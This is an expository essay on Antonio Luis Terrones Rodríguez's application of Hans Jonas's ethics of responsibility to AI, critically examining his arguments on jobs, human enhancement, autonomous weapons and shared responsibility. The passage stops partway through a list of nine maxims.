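# Antonio Luis Terrones Rodríguez on artificial intelligence and the ethics of responsibility

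## The author, Hans Jonas and Spanish applied ethics

Antonio Luis Terrones Rodríguez is a Spanish moral philosopher who writes about artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2018 he has argued, mostly in Spanish and Latin American journals, that AI calls for an ethics of responsibility. Such an ethics concerns what those with power over something vulnerable must do to protect it, including in the distant future. The idea comes from the German philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993), who developed it with ecology and medicine in mind. Terrones Rodríguez combines it with Spanish applied ethics, especially the work of Adela Cortina and Diego Gracia, who ask how people in a particular field can reach sound moral decisions together. He usually calls AI systems "synthetic intellects".

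### Career and writings

Terrones Rodríguez took a first degree in philosophy at the University of Murcia and a master's degree in ethics and democracy at the University of Valencia. He was teaching at the Pontifical Catholic University of Ecuador, in Quito, when his first articles on AI came out. Valencia awarded him a doctorate in 2021 for his thesis, *Inteligencia artificial responsable. Humanismo tecnológico y ciencia cívica*, which proposes a "responsible AI" for which citizens share responsibility. He then did postdoctoral work at Valencia and at the Institute of Philosophy of the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC). Universidad Loyola's staff page, *Terrones Rodríguez, Antonio Luis*, lists him as a tenure-track assistant professor of moral philosophy. It also lists two research projects, one on ethics and inclusive democracy in a technological society (2023–26) and one on building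 values into AI systems (2022–24).

Two articles that Terrones Rodríguez published in 2018 contain the core of his argument. *Inteligencia artificial y ética de la responsabilidad*, in the Colombian journal *Cuestiones de Filosofía*, applies Jonas to work, human enhancement and war. *Deliberación, responsabilidad y prudencia*, in Costa Rica's *Revista Estudios*, adds ideas from Cortina and Gracia. A more political article, *Inteligencia artificial, responsabilidad y compromiso cívico y democrático* (2020), followed in Argentina's *Revista Iberoamericana de Ciencia, Tecnología y Sociedad*. After his doctorate he turned to the environmental harms of AI, with *Inteligencia artificial sostenible y quíntuple hélice* in the Peruvian journal *Areté* and *Ética de la responsabilidad y cuidado en un horizonte de inteligencia artificial* (2023) in Spain's *SCIO*. He co-wrote two articles published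 in 2024. *El valor de la ética aplicada en los estudios de ingeniería*, written with Rocha Bernardi for Ecuador's *Sophia*, discusses ethics in engineering degrees. An article with Marcos Jiménez González in Spain's *Enrahonar*, the newest that Universidad Loyola lists, uses recent films to discuss trust in AI.

The Spanish journal *Pensamiento* published one more article, *Perspectivas éticas aplicadas sobre el campo de la inteligencia artificial* (2025), but had accepted it in January 2020, so it doesn't show what Terrones Rodríguez thought in 2025. The article classifies four writers on AI by ethical tradition. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who hopes that technology will defeat ageing and death, is classed as a hedonist utilitarian, the philosopher Nick Bostrom as a Kantian, and Shannon Vallor, who fears that automation will deprive professionals of practice in moral skills, as an Aristotelian.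 The computer scientist Bill Hibbard is also placed near Kant, because he uses John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" (choosing principles without knowing one's own position in society) to combine many people's values in one system. Bostrom's label fits least well, since one of his two criteria for moral status is the capacity to suffer, which is closer to utilitarianism than to Kant.

### Jonas on technology and responsibility

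Jonas published his main book in German in 1979; the English version is *The Imperative of Responsibility*. Much of it grew out of essays from the 1970s, and one of these, *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1973), already contains the opening argument. In it, Jonas held that all earlier ethics had assumed three things: that the human condition was fixed, that what was good for human beings could be determined easily enough on that basis, and that human action, and therefore responsibility, did not reach far.

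Jonas illustrates this with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at human cleverness. Men plough the earth every year, yet it remains "deathless" and "unwearied", and their work leaves no lasting mark on it. On this view, nature needs no protection. Right and wrong arise inside the city, between people who deal with one another. Rules such as "love your neighbour", "do as you would be done by" and "never treat another person merely as a means" all assume that these people are alive at the same time. A good person also needed no expert knowledge. Kant thought ordinary intelligence was enough to know one's duty, and nobody blamed a careful, well-meaning person for unintended effects that came much later.

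Jonas argued that modern technology has overturned all this. Ecological damage revealed that human action can harm the whole biosphere, and we become responsible for whatever is in our power. The effects of technology spread across the globe and over generations, and many are irreversible. They also accumulate, so later generations act in circumstances the first agents never faced, where past experience is of little help. Human beings have themselves become objects of technology. Jonas discusses slowing ageing, controlling behaviour with drugs or implanted electrodes, and genetically designing future people. The old rules still hold between neighbours, but they don't cover questions of this scale.

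Knowledge becomes a duty under such conditions, though nobody can fully meet it, because the power to act grows faster than the power to predict. Jonas therefore made admitting ignorance a part of ethics. He also asked for a new kind of humility, one that comes from having more power than foresight and judgment rather than from being weak, as it did in the past.

From this Jonas derived a new imperative, which he worded in several ways. One version runs: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." He contrasted it with Kant's categorical imperative, which tells each person to act only on a principle that he or she could will as a universal law. Kant's imperative tests for consistency, and Jonas pointed out that one can consistently imagine humanity ending one day, or the present generation securing its happiness through the misery of later ones.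 He thought Kant's other well-known formula, on treating persons as ends, also failed, because it covers only contemporaries. Since consistency could not ground the duty to keep humanity going, Jonas looked for another basis and held that its ultimate ground could only be metaphysical.

Jonas also meant the new imperative for public policy rather than private conduct. Kant asked individuals to imagine what would happen if everyone acted as they did, whether or not anyone will. Jonas was concerned with what societies do collectively, where the effects actually become general.

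All this depends on a particular idea of responsibility. At a round table in Austria in 1981, in remarks that Terrones Rodríguez quotes at length, Jonas distinguished two senses of the word. In the legal sense, people answer for what they have done, provided they can still be caught. Jonas did not count this as a principle of moral action, since it applies only after the deed and has no effect once the culprit is gone. In the other sense, people must do something for a being because its fate depends on them. His model is the parent and the child. A parent must feed an infant because the infant depends on the parent, not to make up for a past wrong or in the hope of repayment.

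That absence of reciprocity makes the model attractive for thinking about future generations, who can never repay anyone. Jonas concluded that each human being has an obligation to ensure that people exist on earth in the future, in conditions that allow them to live as human beings. The analogy is incomplete, because a child already exists and can suffer from neglect, whereas people who are never born cannot complain. This is presumably why Jonas called the obligation "transcendent or metaphysical" and did not treat it as a debt to particular people.

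If nobody can predict distant effects with confidence, we need another way to find out what needs protection. Jonas proposes the heuristics of fear, which means imagining a technology's worst effects first. In a passage from the 1979 book that Terrones Rodríguez quotes, Jonas argues that people recognise evil more easily than good because it is more obvious and more urgent, they disagree about it less, and they do not have to look for it. Imagination has to work together with feeling, because we will not act to prevent a catastrophe that leaves us cold. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015) writes in *Heurystyka strachu* that we recognise what matters when we see that it is at stake.

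Fear in this sense helps us discover what we value, but it is not evidence of how likely the catastrophe is. Jonas needed a further rule for choosing between conflicting forecasts, which was to give the bad prognosis precedence over the good.

The rule matters most where the stakes are highest. Every action is partly a wager, but Jonas held that no one may ever gamble with "the existence or the essence of man" as a whole. This ban is the centre of what he called the principle of responsibility. The word "essence" extends it well beyond extinction. Giving schoolchildren drugs on a mass scale to make them want to learn might kill nobody, and parents might consent, but Jonas saw such measures as a step "from responsible subjects to programmed behavior systems". Essence is a much less clear test than survival, because people disagree about what makes a life human, and Jonas himself wrote that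 technology forces us to rethink our image of man.

In a later essay, "Technology as a Subject for Ethics" (1982), Jonas gathered his case into five reasons why modern technology is a matter for ethics at all. *A Filosofia da Tecnologia em Hans Jonas* (2025) treats the essay as the complement of his earlier sketch of a philosophy of technology. Terrones Rodríguez adopts all five reasons:

- The effects of technology are ambivalent. It threatens harm even when people use it for good ends, since each success adds to a power that is itself dangerous.
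- Its application is close to automatic. Once a capacity exists, there is pressure to use it and enlarge it, until those who wield the power become, in Jonas's image, its subjects.
- It reaches far in space and time. Use tends to grow to a large scale, and thereby involves every part of the planet and people not yet born.
- It puts an end to a purely human-centred ethics, because the same power bears on all other living things.
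- It raises a metaphysical question. Earlier moralists could take the presence of human beings in the world as given. Once humanity is able to destroy itself, someone has to say why there should be a humanity at all.

Terrones Rodríguez states the fourth reason more firmly than Jonas did in 1973. He holds that the power of technology demands an ethics that is not centred on human beings. Jonas said only that it was no longer senseless to ask whether nature has a moral claim in its own right, and conceded that anyone who protects nature for the sake of human survival is still reasoning in the old, human-centred way. The fifth reason is the least practical but matters most to the theory, because it is the only foundation for the duty to future generations.

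### Cortina on applied ethics and Gracia on deliberation

An imperative addressed to public policy establishes what a hospital or a software company must never risk, but not how to choose among the many options that avoid that risk. For help with that choice, Terrones Rodríguez turns to two Spanish philosophers. Adela Cortina is emeritus professor of ethics and political philosophy at the University of Valencia and has written about AI in *¿Inteligencia artificial comunicativa?* (2026). Diego Gracia is a physician and philosopher from Madrid whose field is bioethics.

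In a 1996 article in the Spanish journal *Isegoría*, Cortina described applied ethics as a "critical hermeneutics", a critical interpretation of human activities. She rejected the more obvious method of taking a general principle, such as utility or respect for persons, and applying it to cases. In her view, moral principles are already at work in medicine, business and engineering, often without anyone having stated them. Applied ethics should identify these principles and examine the particular form a common principle takes in each field. In medicine, for example, respect for persons partly takes the form of asking patients for their informed consent.

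Terrones Rodríguez takes Cortina's work to have two consequences for AI. The first is that philosophers cannot work alone, because any judgment depends on knowledge held by the people who build and use the systems. The second is that no single moral theory is enough. Cortina regarded each of the great ethical traditions as one-sided, so Aristotle, Kant and the utilitarians have to complement one another. This explains why Terrones Rodríguez draws on both Jonas and Aristotle. The method is weak in a young industry, where the principles already at work may be few or mainly commercial. Terrones Rodríguez recognizes part of this difficulty. Every field that joins the discussion brings its own interests, which can obstruct agreement, so he wants the whole group to lay the foundations rather than any single participant.

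Gracia writes about how such a group should reason. Deliberation, an idea he takes from Aristotle, is shared reasoning about uncertain matters, where no proof is available and different people see different sides of the case. It requires facts, but facts do not settle what anyone ought to do. His main warning, in a 2016 article, is against treating problems as dilemmas. A dilemma allows two answers, one right and one wrong, while a problem allows several courses of action, and those who deliberate have to look for all of them before deciding which is reasonable. Gracia thinks most moral questions are problems, and that people who are uneasy with uncertainty tend to turn them into dilemmas too early. For instance, Terrones Rodríguez mentions options for AI in a profession that range from refusing certain systems in some sectors, through gradual introduction, to full adoption, even though the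 question of whether to let AI in sounds like a dilemma.

Good deliberation also requires certain attitudes. Terrones Rodríguez takes one of them, "active respect", from Cortina. It means not only tolerating other people's views but also taking an interest in understanding their projects and helping them along, so long as the projects are morally respectable. He also draws on Aristotle's idea of prudence (*phronesis*), the intellectual virtue of deliberating well about what is good for life as a whole, in matters for which there is no technical rule.

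Jonas's and Gracia's ideas do not fit together easily. Terrones Rodríguez describes deliberation as a "more subjective and relativist" way of thinking, and writes that there are no absolute truths in ethics. But Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity is absolute, and he complained that his contemporaries had stopped believing in objective value just when they needed wisdom most. Terrones Rodríguez responds by ranking responsibility above deliberation. He argues that the principle of responsibility must shape whatever a group decides, and that deliberation without responsibility no longer deserves the name. This is workable, but it exempts one principle from discussion, and a participant who does not accept Jonas's metaphysics could reasonably ask why.

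## Responsibility toward the future

The case for applying Jonas's principle to AI is in the 2018 article in *Cuestiones de Filosofía*. Terrones Rodríguez does not lay it out step by step there, but his reasoning comes to this:

1. The power of AI is growing fast, and nobody can foresee its effects well.
2. Technology is not morally neutral, so its makers cannot treat those effects as a purely technical matter.
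3. The more power people have over something, the greater their duty to protect it.
4. Nobody may gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity.
5. AI could put one or the other at stake.
6. Those who develop and use AI must therefore imagine its worst effects and act on them now.

### From ecology to AI

The claims about neutrality, duty and gambling come from Jonas. Terrones Rodríguez links duty to power with a formula from Josep M. Esquirol, a reader of Jonas: "as much responsibility as technical power". On neutrality, he adds that research in science and technology serves the profits of certain sectors more than the common good. Jonas also said that technological power exceeds our ability to predict its effects. Terrones Rodríguez's evidence that this holds for AI includes the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading shook the stock market, and the forecasts of Bostrom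 and Kurzweil.

Terrones Rodríguez himself extends Jonas's ideas from ecology to AI, in one sentence and without a separate argument. He notes that Jonas wrote the 1979 book to awaken ecological awareness, and considers its ideas very valuable for the future challenges of AI as well. Some of these challenges are closer to Jonas's concerns than others. Human enhancement was already one of his subjects, since he had written about slowing ageing and controlling behaviour. Job losses are much further from the irreversible damage that worried him, because a government can retrain or compensate people who lose their work.

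The article relies partly on an expert survey to show that AI might affect humanity as a whole. Terrones Rodríguez takes the survey from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Müller and Bostrom ran it in 2012 and 2013 and describe it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked four groups when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The combined median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

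These numbers are less reliable than they appear in the article's table. Only 170 of the 549 people invited replied, and 72 of the replies came from participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a field whose members are committed to building such machines. Müller and Bostrom also excluded "never" answers from the averages, and 16.5% of respondents gave that answer to the 90% question. The mean year for a 50% chance was 2081, four decades later than the median, because some respondents chose very distant dates.

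Terrones Rodríguez uses the table to show, correctly, that experts disagree, but dates alone don't show how dangerous the machines would be. The article leaves out a survey result that bears more directly on Jonas's ban. On average, respondents gave an 18% chance that the long-run effect of such machines would be "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The most-cited AI researchers gave 8%, and the conference participants 24%.

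Newer forecasts have superseded the dates in Terrones Rodríguez's table. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. But Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports a median of 2050 from a panel of experts and practised forecasters polled in April and May about a different target, AI that outperforms top experts at 90% of non-physical tasks for at most five times the cost of a person. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared earlier forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress, which is some reason to take the early dates seriously. If the early dates are right, there is far less time for the public debate Terrones Rodríguez wants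 than a reader of his table would have supposed in 2018.

### Jobs

The article's first case is work. Terrones Rodríguez observes that automation used to threaten mainly routine jobs, and that AI now also threatens professions that had been safe. One of his examples is a warehouse robot that moves a box every second, while a person takes six seconds. He adds that the robot doesn't tire or get injured and, for the moment, has no labour rights.

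Like Jonas, Terrones Rodríguez starts by imagining a catastrophe, which here is AI affecting the professions on a large scale. He then asks public and private institutions to commission specialised studies of what AI would do in each profession. The people responsible for a sector and the people affected would use these studies to discuss what to do, and could choose anything from full adoption to refusal. This advice is sensible and more practical than most of what Jonas wrote. It is less clear why it needs Jonas's principle, which concerns the survival and essence of humanity.

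Terrones Rodríguez writes that survival may be in question because work is the main support of families and its stability is in doubt for the coming decades. This is a very loose use of "survival". Mass unemployment would be a disaster for the people who suffered it, but it would not end the species, and societies can share out income in other ways.

The argument from essence is harder to assess because Terrones Rodríguez doesn't define the essences he has in mind. He says that some AI systems may endanger the essence of the human being in certain professions, by transforming the professional's function or replacing it entirely. A few lines later he worries about the essence of the professions themselves, and mentions doctors and teachers. If the essence of teaching is to pass on knowledge, a program that explains algebra well serves it, but the same program could destroy it if the essence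 is a relationship in which an adult helps a child to grow up. A sector study can measure exam results and count lost posts, but it cannot establish which description of teaching is correct.

Cortina's applied ethics helps somewhat here, since teachers could say what they think teaching is for. But they have jobs to protect, so pupils and parents would need a say too.

### Human enhancement

The second case is the use of technology to improve healthy human beings. Medicine has traditionally aimed to repair the body. Transhumanists want to go further, using technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. Terrones Rodríguez reasons that, on Jonas's view, challenging ageing and death would call the essence of humanity into question. But he qualifies this, because advances in biotechnology, helped by AI, have already prevented many diseases. He is troubled instead by a deeper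 change of the kind Kurzweil hopes for, in which people "transcend" biology by merging with machines.

The article gives no way to distinguish medicine from transcendence, though most readers will probably share the intuition. A treatment that prevents heart disease also postpones death. A pacemaker replaces part of a biological function with a machine, and nobody thinks this makes the patient less human. If mortality is part of the human essence, much of ordinary medicine works against that essence, and if it isn't, the objection to Kurzweil needs another basis.

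Terrones Rodríguez himself describes a rival view of essence when he traces transhumanism partly to a humanist tradition, from Pico della Mirandola to Kant, that saw human beings as endlessly perfectible and not bound to a fixed nature. Someone in that tradition could say that remaking ourselves is the most human thing we do. Terrones Rodríguez reports this view but does not answer it.

His recommendation is also milder than his premises imply. He asks for a discussion that would secure the greatest benefit and the least impact for humanity, which means weighing gains against losses. Jonas's ban rules out such weighing once the essence of humanity is at stake. Perhaps Terrones Rodríguez means that the participants should first determine whether it is at stake, but they would still need a criterion for deciding that.

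Jonas objected that drugging schoolchildren turns responsible people into programmed ones, which suggests defining the essence of humanity as the capacity to act responsibly. On that definition, controlling people's behaviour threatens this essence, but a longer life doesn't. Whether Kurzweil's merger threatens it would depend on details such as who controls the software and whether the person can refuse an update. This definition is narrower than what either philosopher meant by essence, but a committee could use it.

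### Fear as a guide to action

Terrones Rodríguez rejects the obvious complaint that the heuristics of fear makes people hostile to technology. He writes that imagining a bad outcome need not mean flat opposition to AI in the professions, because the exercise is only a necessary condition for an ethics directed at the future and comes before the decision.

The reply answers the charge of technophobia, but it gives fear a much smaller role, as a guide to what people should study and not to when they should refuse a system. On work, the article does not follow Jonas's rule of preferring the bad prognosis, since full adoption remains an option however bad the imagined outcome.

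Henriques does apply something like it in *Entre a destruição e a redenção*. Starting from an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who believes that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, Henriques concludes that societies should hold back new technologies until they have enough data to dismiss the bad prognoses. This at least sets a threshold, but it is very hard to meet, because much of the evidence about a technology comes from using it, and pessimists can always come up with another bad prognosis.

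There is also reason to fear doing nothing. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, lost his father to a disease that became curable a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, though he also thinks companies should now slow down. He has a commercial interest in building AI, but the argument does not depend on it.

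Jonas would presumably answer that a lost cure, however painful, does not put humanity as a whole at stake, whereas some technologies might. That answer works as long as only one option carries such a risk. But if a careful country refuses to build a dangerous system and a careless one builds it, refusing could also lead to catastrophe, and the rule of giving more weight to the worse forecast can't decide between the options. People then have to estimate how likely each outcome is, which Jonas hoped to avoid.

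One solution is to agree in advance on what would count as a reason to act. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend tying changes of plan to observable events, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes that once a company has trained a much stronger model, it should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting that model help build the next. Terrones Rodríguez's approach does not rule out such triggers, and his sector studies would be a good place to set them. For example, a health service could decide beforehand what rate of missed diagnoses would make it withdraw a system.

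### The duty to future people

Jonas based the duty to future generations on metaphysics. The best-known objection comes from the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who helped found discourse ethics, which holds that norms are valid when everyone concerned could agree to them in free and rational discussion. In *Ética, ecología y una vida auténtica sobre la tierra*, Miranda and Ferraro (2018) set out Apel's case and defend Jonas against most of it.

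Apel agreed that a technological society needs an ethics of responsibility, but he thought a claim about the nature of being was too abstract a basis for it. He started instead from the practice of argument. Anyone who argues seriously, including scientists, already accepts rules about how to reach agreement, and these rules have ethical content. From this Apel derived a shared responsibility for the worldwide effects of collective activities such as industry, and he held that people should organise this responsibility through public discussion. He also thought that Jonas focused too much on future consequences and too little on what people must take charge of in the present.

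On this last point Miranda and Ferraro side with Apel, but they reject the charge of abstraction. They argue that Jonas begins from the fact that human beings exist and have power over other things, and that he reverses Kant's claim that we can because we must, holding instead that we must because we can. They add that critics accuse discourse ethics of a fallacy of its own, deriving moral norms from the logic of argument alone.

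Miranda and Ferraro's defence shows that Jonas's starting point is concrete, but not how a duty follows from it, and they concede that one can question the derivation. The claim that people ought to go on existing goes beyond the fact that they exist, and someone can deny it without misdescribing the world. Apel's approach has a different weakness regarding the future, because people who are not yet born cannot join the discussion. Somebody has to speak for them, and those present must already believe that future people count.

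How much this matters for AI depends on the duty in question. Jonas needed metaphysics to claim that there must be human beings in the future, but the duty not to ruin the lives of people who will exist anyway needs much less justification. Under nearly every moral theory, it is wrong to leave a hidden bomb that will injure a child a hundred years from now. Terrones Rodríguez's two cases mostly concern the duty not to ruin lives, since the workers who lose their living and the people whom Kurzweil's technologies would change already exist or will exist. Even extinction would kill everyone alive at the time, which is reason enough to prevent it. Metaphysics is needed only to object to an end to humanity that harms nobody, such as a whole generation freely deciding to have no children.

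Terrones Rodríguez quotes Jonas on the metaphysical obligation without defending it, and his practical proposals do not rely on it. When he asks those responsible and those affected to work out measures together, he is closer to Apel than to Jonas. This is unsurprising, since he draws heavily on Cortina, who helped translate Apel into Spanish. Santos, in *Ética da responsabilidade e ética do discurso*, finds that Jonas and Apel agree on the need for a universal ethics concerned with humanity's future but differ over how to formulate it. A reader can therefore reject Jonas's foundation and still accept most of what Terrones Rodríguez recommends. The absolute ban on gambling is harder to keep, because a group that decides by discussion might decide to gamble.

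### Is the principle too vague?

The Spanish philosopher Javier Echeverría made more practical criticisms, which Miranda and Ferraro also discuss. He complained that Jonas never says which technologies he means, and that he judges technology by moral values alone when economic, political and military values are also involved. He also found it unclear whom the imperative addresses. He thought that most people do nothing in daily life that could endanger nature, so the imperative amounted to advice, or even a plea, to the few who have real power. He concluded that no norms for concrete actions follow from it.

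Miranda and Ferraro reply that Jonas was asking what technology means for modern life, which a list of definitions would not have answered. They say a value such as efficiency is good only relative to some goal, whereas a principle can be used to judge the goals as well. As for whom Jonas was addressing, they point to Germany, Britain and Scandinavia, where environmental policy has depended on large numbers of citizens saving energy, recycling and organising politically. They argue that leaving the matter to elites would be naive as well as undemocratic.

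The last reply is strong for ecology but weaker for AI, where a few companies build the most powerful systems and sorting rubbish has no close equivalent. Terrones Rodríguez wants the debate to begin in schools, workplaces and neighbourhood groups, but people there can influence how a local employer uses AI far more easily than which systems a laboratory trains.

Echeverría's complaint about vagueness also applies to the 2018 article, where the term "synthetic intellects" covers both chess programs and Bostrom's superintelligence. The two hardly call for the same caution, since one can refuse a chess program without much thought and reverse the decision a week later. Terrones Rodríguez partly makes up for this vagueness by treating work, enhancement and war separately. His proposed studies of each profession would also produce the concrete norms that Echeverría found lacking in Jonas, though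 the people carrying them out would have to weigh several kinds of drawbacks and benefits, much as Echeverría recommended.

### An "unstoppable" technology

An apparent contradiction remains. Terrones Rodríguez writes that AI is on an "unstoppable march" and that its production follows an unstoppable, even insatiable, logic. Yet he wants societies to look for ways to reject certain systems, and he opens the article by denying that technology has a special logic that puts it beyond good and evil.

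The two claims are compatible when applied to jobs. A hospital cannot stop AI research around the world, but it can decline to buy a diagnostic program. The claims are harder to reconcile when applied to the dangers that Jonas's ban addresses. If someone builds a system that threatens all of humanity, it does not help that one hospital, or even one country, refuses to use it, so protection would require stopping at least some AI research.

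Taken literally, the word would also undermine the argument. Responsibility in Jonas's sense depends on power, so if nobody can affect the course of AI, nobody is responsible for it. Jonas was more careful and, in a passage the article quotes, called the advance of technology only "quasi-compulsory". The forecasts do not support the literal claim either. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, though they urge companies and governments to do so. Such forecasts describe where AI is heading if people do not intervene, which is enough for Terrones Rodríguez's argument.

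## Who bears responsibility for what AI systems do

The third case in Terrones Rodríguez's 2018 article in *Cuestiones de Filosofía* is war. In the other two, work and human enhancement, he mainly asked what people stand to lose. For military robots, he also asked who must answer for what they do, and he assigned that responsibility to the operator alone. By 2020 he was arguing that so many people are involved in modern technology that responsibility for it gets lost, and that society as a whole should share it, which is in tension with his earlier answer.

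### Drones and their operators

Cannons, aircraft and long-range missiles put distance between soldiers and the people they kill. Terrones Rodríguez thinks that AI increases this distance and that soldiers become morally detached from their enemies as a result. He asks whether autonomous robots could follow the laws of war, tell civilians from soldiers, and recognise a wounded soldier and hold their fire. He takes these questions from a 2008 report that Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney wrote for the US Navy. In 2018 he doubted that drones were ready for this, because a decision to shoot depends on much more than identifying what is in a camera image.

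Terrones Rodríguez follows COMEST, a commission that advises UNESCO on the ethics of science and technology, in his view of responsibility. By his account, COMEST holds the human operator responsible for the use of any robotic system. The commission adopted its report on robots in September 2017, according to British Pugwash's *Report of COMEST on Robotics Ethics*. It worried that operators far from the battlefield might experience an attack almost as a game. Terrones Rodríguez adds that armies must answer for how they use robots and find ways to keep that use legal and moral. He also suggests revising international humanitarian law to take account of AI.

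The operator rule stops an officer from blaming the machine, and it works well for a remotely piloted drone, where somebody watches a screen and fires. But the article uses the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou's definition of a drone, which also covers vehicles that run automatically. If a commander launches a machine that selects its own target three hours later, nobody controlled the shot in the ordinary sense. Responsibility is even harder to assign when machines learn, and Alliance VITA, a French campaign group, notes in its summary of the COMEST report that some robots now adjust their own algorithms based on experience.

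COMEST's answer to this was to rule out such weapons. According to the British organisation Scientists for Global Responsibility, it concluded that nobody can legitimately delegate the authority to use lethal force to a machine. The International Committee of the Red Cross likewise insisted, in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), that human beings must keep control over weapons and the use of force. The operator rule therefore makes sense only if there is always an operator with real control. The 2018 article repeats the rule without this condition, so it gives the least guidance on the most autonomous weapons.

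Terrones Rodríguez partly fills this gap in his doctoral thesis, *Inteligencia artificial responsable* (2020). He restates the operator rule there, but also holds that people decide which values go into the design of an autonomous aircraft. Following Deborah Johnson, who works on computer ethics, he wants engineers and the public to discuss those values before anyone builds the aircraft. This makes designers responsible too, though he doesn't say how much of the blame moves from the operator to them.

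Terrones Rodríguez thinks a machine cannot itself answer for what it does. Drawing on the philosopher Juan Jesús Álvarez, he argues that hopes of building an artificial moral agent rest on unproved assumptions, such as the idea that the mind is just the brain and that electronics could duplicate it. The Spanish philosopher Antonio Diéguez is more open to the possibility. In *¿Pueden ser responsables las máquinas?* (2023), he asks whether it is mere prejudice to assume that every moral agent must resemble a human being. He thinks it quite possible that machines will never be conscious, but advises readers to expect some that respond to moral reasons. Even such a machine could not compensate a victim with its own money, so people would still have to decide which of them should pay.

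### How responsibility gets lost

In a 1993 article, Diéguez wrote that when people look for someone to hold responsible for a technology, everyone they ask points to somebody higher up or lower down. Terrones Rodríguez builds on this analysis in his 2020 article in the *Revista Iberoamericana de Ciencia, Tecnología y Sociedad*.

Responsibility is hard to assign partly because decisions pass through networks of connected processes, where it is difficult to tell which step produced the result. Large projects are also collective and keep growing. A research group, the company that funds it, a university department and a government agency may all contribute to the same system. Diéguez also blames technocracy, in which the technical system sets its own goals and politicians merely manage the consequences. Terrones Rodríguez adds instrumental reason, Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno's term for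 thinking that seeks efficient means without examining the ends.

These causes call for different remedies. Contracts, records and clear job descriptions can show who did what in a network or a large project. They do not help against technocracy or instrumental reason, where everyone may have done their job correctly without asking whether the system was worth building. Terrones Rodríguez's remedy mainly addresses technocracy and instrumental reason.

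### Responsible AI

The computer scientist Virginia Dignum proposed a "responsible AI" before Terrones Rodríguez did, and he summarises her version in the thesis. She wants developers to receive training and follow codes of conduct, systems to reason with human values and justify their actions, and everyone concerned to take part. She also pairs three common properties of AI with duties: interactivity with accountability, adaptability with transparency, and autonomy with responsibility. The Montreal Declaration of 2018 lists values, including well-being, privacy and democratic participation, and invites the public to discuss them with technologists and politicians.

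Terrones Rodríguez considers both proposals a first step but finds them philosophically weak. He says they lack solid foundations and a concrete framework for deliberation, and pay too little attention to human rights and the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals for 2030.

The criticism is partly fair. People can't work out from a list of values what to do when privacy conflicts with solidarity, or who should decide. But the thesis itself lists sustainable development among the Declaration's values, which weakens the complaint about the SDGs. Dignum is also more specific than her critic about who answers for a decision. She holds that accountability differs depending on whether a person supervises the system, regulations limit what it can do, it does its own moral reasoning, or it chooses at random.

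Terrones Rodríguez's own framework is the open and responsible innovation model, which he traces to a Dutch research programme that ran from about 2011 to 2016. He objects that the older "triple helix" model, which brings together government, business and universities, treats knowledge as the monopoly of a closed group. His model adds civil society as a fourth partner, and later work adds the environment as a fifth.

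The partners start looking for harms early, while a project can still change. Armin Grunwald, a German specialist in technology assessment, calls this "early engagement", and Terrones Rodríguez compares it to Jonas's heuristics of fear. The partners then consider responsibility in the three dimensions that Grunwald distinguishes:

- The socio-political dimension concerns the effects on society.
- The moral dimension concerns the criteria and codes by which people judge what is done.
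- The epistemic dimension concerns the quality of the knowledge available for that judgment.

The epistemic dimension of responsibility is the least obvious and perhaps the most useful. A hospital with excellent values can still act irresponsibly if it buys a diagnostic program after seeing only the seller's figures, because it could have asked for better evidence.

Terrones Rodríguez takes his idea of civil society from the political scientist Larry Diamond, who describes it as groups that pursue public rather than private ends, accept pluralism, and try to influence the state without taking its place. The article is less clear about how much influence these groups should have. It cites the Spanish philosopher Miguel Ángel Quintanilla, who distinguishes a minimal technological democracy from a full one. In the minimal version, citizens help decide how to use technology in matters of public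 interest, but problems with proven technical solutions stay out of politics. In the full version, they also help design, assess and control technology. Terrones Rodríguez wants to end decision-making by experts alone, so he seems to need the full version. Yet his list of the sectors that AI affects names only politicians, academics, psychologists and technologists before ending in "etc.", which leaves out most of the people who will live with the decisions.

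Terrones Rodríguez intends human rights and the Sustainable Development Goals to guide the discussions. On rights, the article's clearest example is a recruitment tool that Amazon began to develop in 2014. A year later, the company found that the tool was discriminating against women because its data came from a decade of mostly male applicants. Terrones Rodríguez argues that developers should not simply delete sex or skin colour from the data, because they need these variables to detect and correct discrimination, and sometimes to support positive discrimination.

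In his other example, on race, he confuses two studies. The news organisation ProPublica examined a risk-assessment tool made by the company Northpointe. The figures in his article for about 35,000 federal offenders come from Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp's study of a different tool, which federal probation officers use. The mistake matters for an argument about responsibility because different organisations would have to answer for the two tools.

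The article lists uses of AI that the UN Development Programme had identified as supporting the Sustainable Development Goals, such as predicting heart attacks, removing weeds and translating for refugees. Terrones Rodríguez admits that AI cannot solve every problem, and that none of these commitments could succeed without an economy that takes ethics into account. A good purpose also doesn't determine who is responsible for harm. If a chatbot mistranslates a refugee's account of persecution and an official rejects the claim, the refugee is badly harmed even though the chatbot generally serves one of the goals. The agency, the software company and the official could each blame the others.

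### Nine maxims and a warehouse

The 2018 article in *Revista Estudios* is more concrete. As examples of what to consider when deliberating responsibly, Terrones Rodríguez gives nine maxims:

1. Every AI project should have an alternative plan in case the original one fails.
2. No project should damage the economic stability of a society.
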